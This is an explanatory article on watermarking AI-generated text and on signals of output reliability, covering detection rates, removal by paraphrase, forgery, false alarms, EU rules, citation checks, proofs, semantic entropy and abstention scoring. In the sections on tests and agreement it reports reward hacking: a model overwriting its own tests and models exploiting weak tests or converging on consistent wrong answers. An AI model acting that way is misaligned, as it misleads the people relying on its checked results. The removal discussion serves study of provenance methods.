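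Nature Asia describes two modes of watermarking, one that strengthens the mark but slightly lowers quality and another that preserves quality. Google tested the second on live users by giving some of them watermarked answers from its chatbot Gemini. Across nearly 20 million responses, users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers did not differ significantly. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran this test itself and published only aggregate results. The test measured whether people liked the answers, so it provides little evidence about whether the mark survives editing.

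### How much of the mark there is to remove

The public has no way to test the deployed systems, so Nemecek and colleagues added the open-source version of SynthID-Text to two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On 500 open-ended prompts, the watermark changed the prose no more than a different random seed did. It lowered Llama's scores on programming tests by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on Gemma's.

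Detection was much weaker, even though nobody had edited the text. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56 to 59% of marked 400-token passages. On code, its AUROC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, close to guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so few plausible tokens to choose from.

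A flag from this detector on a 200-token passage is strong evidence that the passage came from the marked model, with a likelihood ratio of 39. If the chance was even beforehand, the absence of a flag lowers it only to 38%. SynthID-Text may perform better than these numbers suggest, since the test used the simple average and Google also distributes a trained detector.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic has watermarked text from new Claude models since August 2026. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed older models, back to Claude Opus 3. Six of them may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

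OpenAI was slower to watermark text. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had a text watermark ready but had held it back for about a year. OpenAI's stated concerns included how easily the watermark could be removed, how many people would be wrongly accused, and how it would affect non-native speakers who rely on AI to write. The company extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026, according to an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

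Watermarks that rely on a fixed key make repeated answers to one prompt more alike. OpenAI's method, textGrain, addresses this by keeping some of the usual randomness, with a preset "entropy budget" to control how much. This weakens the signal, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses how well a detector can still perform.

### Paraphrase and translation

The studies that Nemecek and colleagues review broadly agree that a watermark remains detectable after light edits, or after someone mixes marked passages into human writing, as long as enough marked tokens are left. They also agree that paraphrasing with another model weakens it substantially and that translation removes it. Anthropic expects the same of Claude's watermark, though neither Anthropic nor Google has published how often its deployed detector still catches a text after a paraphrase. A translation that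 Claude produces does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. By the same logic, the answers that Dhingra and Pruthi assembled mostly from a base model's text should contain little of it.

In the public debate in August 2026, users made claims that went beyond this evidence. Some complained that the watermark was useless because anyone could remove it, and others complained that nobody could escape it. A tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although no one had published evidence that it worked.

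Secrecy does protect the mark from people trying to find it. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to determine from outside whether Claude Fable 5.1 was watermarked, as Anthropic says it is. The test asked the model to copy a sentence and finish it with one of four words. Under a keyed watermark, the model's preferred word should shift when the preceding tokens change. A published version of the test found no sign of a watermark in ten attempts. In experiments on an open model, a small change in how the watermark treats text copied from the prompt could hide it from the test while leaving it active elsewhere, which may explain the result.

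A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable and almost none in two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. After Anthropic added watermarks to those two, one showed a shift of similar size. Desyatirikov still calls the result inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some versions more than others. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift as large as Fable's. An outsider who knew which family of watermark to look for could not confirm that it was there, so a writer has little hope of finding the marked words and changing only those, though paraphrasing doesn't require knowing which words are marked.

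### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality, provided the attacker can judge whether an answer is good and generate rewrites of it. Against such an attacker, no watermark is what the paper calls strong, meaning that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the text's quality. Removal is possible because a watermark that preserves quality appears in only some of the many equally good ways to write an answer, which leaves good unmarked versions for the attacker to reach.

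Zhang and colleagues expect these assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. They also removed the watermarks of three existing schemes for language models, including one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with only a minor loss of quality.

Those who respond to the theorem usually accept it but dispute its importance. Nemecek and colleagues take it to show that a watermark cannot be permanent, not that removing one is easy. Many people who paste a chatbot's answer into an email or an essay will never try to remove the watermark, so it can still identify their text. The theorem matters more for propagandists and determined students.

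Anthropic argues that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrote it, but not if another model did. The theorem covers only the original watermark, though, and a model that rewrites the text may leave marks of its own. Gemini's version of an essay by Claude should carry Google's watermark, and even a version by a model without a watermark may contain enough unintended signs of AI writing for a detector such as Pangram to identify it.

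A person can also avoid any watermark more simply, by having an unmarked model write the essay. A model that can rewrite Claude's essay without loss of quality could probably have written an acceptable one itself. The value of watermarking therefore depends heavily on whether good unmarked models are available.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model can produce unmarked text. The green list and SynthID-Text both add the watermark while the program picks each word, and the person running the model can leave that step out. To prevent this, a developer has to put the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

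GaussMark plants a watermark by adding random noise to some of a model's weights, and this noise serves as the key. To test a text, the detector works out which small changes to the original weights would make the text more probable, and checks whether they point in the same direction as the noise. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GaussMark and other schemes for false alarms in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* A developer can also plant a watermark by training a model to imitate the output of a watermarked one, so that it learns the pattern.

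Anyone who downloads a model can keep training it. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) calls this an additional challenge and recommends different marking methods for open-weight models than for general-purpose chatbots. Further training changes the weights that hold the watermark, so it could weaken the watermark even if the training is only meant to improve the model's legal vocabulary.

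### Forged marks

If a watermark survives small edits, someone can change the meaning of a genuine answer from Claude or Gemini, and the altered text will still appear to come from that model. In the 200-token example with *h* = 1, replacing ten tokens lowers *z* from 6.5 to about 5.9, still far above the threshold. A single "not" can reverse a text's meaning.

Puccetti finds the opposite weakness in digital signatures. A signed label in a file's metadata is very hard to forge but easy to remove, for instance by copying the text into another document. Combining signatures with watermarks doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can delete the signed label and then edit the watermarked text. A more sophisticated forger may try to learn the watermark well enough to write new text that carries it. Some schemes make this harder by letting anyone check for a mark with a public key that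 can't be used to create one, but SynthID-Text uses the same secret key to create and check marks.

Even a genuine watermark may point to the wrong author. If a person writes an essay and Claude revises it heavily, the result can carry the watermark, and a detector cannot distinguish it from an essay that Claude wrote. If Claude corrects only the grammar, it may change too few words for a detector to find a watermark.

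### False alarms and the choice of key

The main advantage of a watermark over a classifier such as Pangram is that its false positive rate is supposed to be mathematically guaranteed. Dao and colleagues show that this guarantee is often weaker than it looks. Many schemes guarantee a rate of, say, 1% only on average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for everything. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a provider that picks the tenth key wrongly flags ten times as many texts as it advertises. A key could have such a high rate if, for example, it favours phrases that are common in ordinary writing.

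In tests of 1,000 keys, some of textGrain's flagged far more than the advertised 1% of unmarked text. The version of SynthID-Text that providers probably use sets its threshold by scoring a sample of unmarked text, so its guaranteed false-positive rate holds only for similar text. On Python code, every key exceeded the intended rate. The highest rate among all the text and image watermarks tested was above 40%. OpenAI and Google keep their detectors' details private, so the tests used a reconstruction of textGrain and the published version of SynthID-Text.

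For schemes whose average false positive rate is reliable, Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold. If the average over all keys is at most 0.0025%, no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. A provider that picks a key at random can therefore be 99.5% sure of wrongly flagging no more than one human text in 200. In the green-list example, this means raising the threshold from a *z* of about 2.3, where the false positive rate is 1%, to about 4.1. Most schemes lose little detection power as a result. The stricter threshold doesn't work for a detector that depends on a sample, as the deployed SynthID-Text probably does, and Dao and colleagues advise against such detectors wherever a false accusation would do serious harm.

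### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form and to make it detectable. Providers must do both, according to Conventus Law's summary of the European Commission guidelines. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible. Under the Digital Omnibus, the amendment to the Act adopted in July, the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, a date that the consultancy Timewell (2026) confirmed in November.

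Under a separate rule, those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest have to label it unless a person has reviewed it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that a grammar check does not count as a review.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026, gives providers a recognized way to show compliance with the marking rule. It calls for signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with optional logging of outputs, according to the news-standards body IPTC (2026). The law firm Freshfields reports that providers must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens but may leave shorter text unmarked. At 200 tokens, the simple detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested missed 61% of marked passages. The Code seems to reflect this difficulty, since it lists watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable mechanisms, according to the law firm PLMJ.

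As of 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI are not on the list, but the law applies to them anyway. A signature doesn't prove that a company marks its text. Google and Anthropic say they do so by default. OpenAI offers its watermark as an option to developers who use its API and is introducing it by default only in the EU. In early November, Timewell could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual ChatGPT users.

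Few outsiders can check any of this, because Anthropic's detector is open only to some business customers and to approved organizations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. Wider access would let more people verify a text's origin, but it would also let them keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer found the mark. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release matching outputs with and without the watermark, disclose their settings and error rates, and allow independent audits. An audit could also check Anthropic's assurance that the mark doesn't identify users. External tests can't settle this, because a provider could secretly give each customer a different key.

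Each provider's detector detects only that provider's watermark, so a teacher with a suspicious essay would have to try several. Puccetti proposes a central service that would send a text to every participating provider's detector. The service would need very strict thresholds, because if ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, nearly 10% of students' own essays would be flagged by at least one detector.

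## Which signals of reliability remain when wording is no longer evidence?

Even a watermark that survived every rewrite would only show where a text came from. If readers can't tell from a text's wording whether it is true, they need evidence that training doesn't easily erase. Three conditions can make a signal last.

The most dependable signal is a check against something the model did not write. An invented book won't appear in a library catalogue, and a faulty program will fail when run, however well the model describes them.

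A signal can also last if an unreliable source would lose more by faking it than it would gain. Michael Spence described this condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which shows that employers might pay more for educated workers even if education taught the workers nothing useful. Suppose employers can't observe ability, so they pay 2 to people with enough education and 1 to everyone else. A year of education costs an able person 0.5 and a less able person 1. If employers require a year and a half, an able person spends 0.75 to earn 1 more, but a less able person would have to spend 1.5, so only able people get the education. Any requirement between one and two years separates the two groups. If a year cost everyone 0.5, they would all get the education and employers would learn nothing from it. A confident tone has this weakness, because it is no harder for a model to produce when the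 answer is wrong.

Finally, a signal may last because nobody has trained on it. This is the weakest protection, since it ends when a developer starts rewarding the signal or repeatedly uses it to choose between models.

| Signal | What protects it | Has anyone trained a model on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Catalogues and the cited works | Yes, with ratings of supporting quotations |
| Tests of programs | Inputs that the model can't predict or alter | Yes, and models exploited weak tests |
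| Machine-checked proofs | The proof checker | Yes, with good results on problems that people had formalized |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Only staying out of training | Yes, and a model became consistently wrong |
| Probes of internal activity | Staying out of training, or running on a frozen copy | Yes, with mixed results |
| Predictions from the question or the training data | The model writes neither | Apparently not |
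| Declining to answer when errors cost points | An answer key and the price of a wrong guess | Yes, with partial success |

### Citations

Invented references are among the easiest fabrications to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large collections. They counted only the increase in unmatched titles since language models came into wide use, because some real references also fail to match. By August 2025, the increase ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend held until December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

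Other counts show the same rise. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes an audit in *The Lancet* that found fabricated references in one in every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in every 458 in 2025 and one in every 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found fabricated references in nearly 300 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that fabricated references at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

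Zhao and colleagues also found more invented references in papers whose wording suggested AI use, with a correlation of 0.44 across research fields. In academic papers, such wording can therefore be a weak sign of unreliability, but looking up the references is far more informative.

Few people seem to look up the references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. In a sample of biology preprints that they followed into journals, 85% of the invented references remained. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told Lin Zichen (林姿辰, 2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. Topaz began the audit after an AI tool added an invented reference to a commentary that Topaz was polishing. Topaz checked all the references but missed the invented one,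 which a journal editor caught.

Automatic checkers make mistakes too, and because invented references are rare, even a checker with a small error rate raises mostly false alarms. In *Testing Our Foundations*, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which reported that 17% of the references in recent surveys of language-model research were phantoms. Nearly all of these came from errors in how the software extracted and classified references, and the corrected rate is about 0.14%. At that rate, 10,000 references would contain about 14 fabricated ones. A checker that caught all 14 but wrongly flagged 1% of the real references would raise about 114 flags, 88% of them false.

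A real reference may still fail to support the claim. Barlow's *How to Check for AI Hallucinations*, a guide from the detection company GPTZero, gives the example of an essay that cites a study of teachers' workload as evidence that AI improves grades. To catch this, a person or another model has to read the study, which takes longer than a catalogue search and leaves more room for error.

A model rewarded whenever its references exist could learn to cite real but irrelevant ones. Rewarding references that support the model's claims works better, but doesn't guarantee that the claims are true. In 2022, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back its answers with quotations from web pages, using people's ratings as the reward. Raters judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions high quality. But it could also support a false answer with a genuine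 quotation. For example, it answered that Red Bull gives you wings and quoted the company's slogan.

### Tests and proofs

For programs and mathematics, a computer can check the answer directly. The usual way to check a program is to run it on inputs with known results. If a program fails on 5% of inputs, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 random tests all miss the fault, but only a 0.6% chance that 100 tests do.

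That calculation assumes that the tests did not influence the program. A model trained to pass particular tests may write programs that handle those inputs and fail on others. Wen and colleagues saw evaluators accept more wrong programs after such training, and the small Qwen model learned to overwrite its tests. Tests are therefore good evidence under training only if the model cannot change them or predict which ones it will face.

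A machine-checked proof covers every case. The model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. Persuasive wording has no effect on the kernel. Unless the kernel has a bug or the axioms contradict each other, it will never accept a proof of a false statement, so this signal, in Spence's sense of the term, is impossible to fake.

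The kernel can't check that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. It is therefore possible to prove that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, although the answer in ordinary arithmetic is −1. A theorem can also be empty because nothing meets its conditions. For example, anything can be proved about numbers that are both greater than 1 and less than 0. A proof may also rely on an added axiom that assumes the conclusion, although Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

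If a model earned rewards for accepted proofs and could choose its own statements, weak or empty statements would be the easiest way to earn them. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from Lean's proof checks, solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had translated those problems into Lean beforehand. Someone has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, but this is manageable because a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. A bigger limitation is that most questions people ask a chatbot, such as where someone was born, have no proof for a kernel to check.

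### Agreement between repeated answers

For a question about a birthplace, a user can ask the model several times and see whether the answers agree, since a model that is guessing often guesses differently each time. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method collects several answers, typically ten, and uses a language model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "The answer is Paris" count as one. In its simplest form, the measure is

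entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If ten answers split into groups of 4, 3 and 3, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

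Rephrasing an answer doesn't change its group, so this signal doesn't depend on style. But an entropy of 0 shows only that the model is consistent. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch arbitrary errors and say it will miss errors the model makes every time. Huang and colleagues' results suggest chat tuning makes such errors more common.

Directly rewarding agreement between a model's answers can destroy agreement as a signal of reliability. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each mathematics problem several times and, without an answer key, rewarded the attempts that matched the most common answer. If ten attempts split 4, 3 and 3 between three answers, the four with the most common answer would earn the reward whether or not they were right.

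Rewarding the model for matching its own most common answer at first worked about as well as training with correct answers, because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. With longer training, accuracy collapsed. The model could earn full reward by always giving the same answer, and it came to favour consistent wrong answers. A user who measured semantic entropy at that point would have seen a value near 0 and concluded that the model was confident in its answers. Taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model made training more stable, probably because the model could no longer change its own target.

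### Probes of internal activity

Probes of a model's internal activity can work well on the kind of data they were fitted to but poorly on other kinds, as Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They tested several detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied documents or data. A leading detector, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of 0.73 on the output of a small Llama 2 model.

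RAGTruth mixes three tasks, however. The model made things up in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flagged every text from structured data and nothing else, and it had an AUROC of 0.71 without using anything the model had written. Within single tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data, which is worse than guessing. Most of ReDeEP's apparent ability to detect errors probably came from distinguishing the tasks, which is easy because the structured data has a distinctive format.

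A much simpler probe scored 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole, but only 0.51 when the researchers applied it to SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied documents. The other four methods they transferred this way scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Hopkins and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tested lie detectors on new types of lie.

Training on probes has had mixed results. Prasad and colleagues reduced false claims, but Cundy and Gleave sometimes produced evasive models. Probes may also fail on new data. If a probe has learned to recognize a task instead of an error, using it as a reward on other kinds of text would train the model toward something unrelated to truth.

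Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with naive rules and testing it on data not used to tune it. They also suggest pursuing narrower goals, such as detecting whether a model knows anything about a particular person, instead of building a single probe for all errors. Users of most commercial chatbots can't run probes, because the companies don't give them access to the model's internal activity.

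### The question and the training data

The naive rule did nearly as well as ReDeEP because the task alone is a good guide to the risk of error. Individual questions are also a good guide, and a model can't make itself look more reliable by rewording a question that somebody else wrote.

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, measured this risk for 369,837 questions from 13 collections. A language model labelled each question for 17 features, such as vagueness and nested clauses. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question, and the question counted as risky if at least four of the answers were wrong. With the other features equal, a lack of specificity multiplied the odds of a worse rating by 2.4, complex clauses multiplied them by 1.8, and having enough information to be answerable cut them to a third. For example, if a specific question has a 20% chance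 of being risky, an otherwise similar vague one has a 37% chance. Rare words and superlatives, which can confuse people, made little difference.

These are correlations measured on a model that is now old. Watson and colleagues caution that answerable and unanswerable questions differed in too many other ways to separate the effects. They suggest rewriting vague questions before a model answers them, but leave testing whether this prevents errors to later experiments.

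Another predictor is how often the relevant facts appear in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a link. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only by having seen them. The share of such facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared. If a fifth of birthday facts appear only once, a base model that has learned the statistics of its training text well should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors, such as by teaching the model to decline to answer.

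In practice, how often a question's wording appears in a model's training data only weakly predicts whether the model will answer correctly. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used models from the RedPajama project, whose training text of 1.3 trillion tokens is public. They counted how often short sequences of tokens from each question occurred in that text. For open-ended factual questions, these counts predicted correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.6. The probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor.

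Combining training-data counts with the model's probabilities helped somewhat. When one classifier received the counts and the question's probability as well as the answer's, its accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on one set of trivia questions and from 59% to 73% on another, though results on the second set varied widely between runs. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't make these counts for most commercial models. Models can also make errors about frequently mentioned subjects. Cheang and colleagues found that false associations caused a much larger share of the errors on popular subjects than on obscure ones.

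Neither study trained a model on its predictor, so the effects of such training can only be inferred. A model that lost reward for answering risky questions could not disguise the question, so it could avoid the penalty only by declining to answer. This would prevent some errors but also withhold answers it knew. The predictors would then need updating, because they describe the model's errors before that training. Whatever the training, they would also give two different answers to the same question the same score, even if one was right and the other wrong.

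### Making a wrong guess expensive

If a model declines when it is likely to be wrong, the answers it does give become more trustworthy. Most benchmarks discourage declining. When a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, any guess that might be right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

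They propose putting a confidence target *t* in the instructions, so that the model knows it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At a target of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it does better to abstain.

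| Chance of being right | Ordinary marking | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

This meets Spence's condition, because an unreliable model loses more than it gains by answering. Better wording doesn't reduce the loss as long as the marker compares the answer with a key. Stating the target also matters, because the same model can then adjust how readily it answers to how serious an error would be.

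Benchmarks have begun to penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which cites Kalai and colleagues, describes a test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. This corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, so a model that is 60% confident should still guess. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company behind the test, Artificial Analysis, has added it to its main index and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a stricter penalty of 4 points, equivalent to a target of 0.8, to products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It doesn't disclose the penalty to them, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points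 out that four older benchmarks still in wide use, including MMLU and GSM8K, give no credit for abstaining.

A test needs to count both errors and right answers, because a low hallucination rate is reassuring only if the model also answers a useful number of questions. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 currently has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

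It is harder to say whether laboratories train their chatbots this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain, but it does not commit the company to a scoring rule. The best evidence about training comes from research on open models, where the first attempt failed. Wu and colleagues put a different target in each prompt and set the penalty to match, but their model's error rate was about the same whatever the target.

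*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training method, GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers abstain, scoring 0, and two are wrong. At a target of 0.5, each wrong answer scores −1, which is 0.75 below the average. At a target of 0.9, it scores −9, which is 6.75 below the average. After the division, both become −1.73, so the model can't learn that errors are worse at the higher target. In most groups, the answers earned only one or two different rewards, so the size of the penalty had no effect.

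He and colleagues removed the division and, as training went on, scaled down the rewards for high targets so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate. On eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 made their small Qwen model abstain on 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 26 to about 10, and right ones fell from about 55 to about 41.

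The model had clearly learned to respond to the target but did not meet it. At a target of 0.9, each error loses 9 points. The model's answers were right 81% of the time, so they lost an average of 0.9 points each, and it would have scored higher by declining every question. It had also trained on mathematics and factual questions with known answers, which open-ended writing lacks. Kalai and colleagues warn that when another language model does the marking, it may sometimes accept a bluff.
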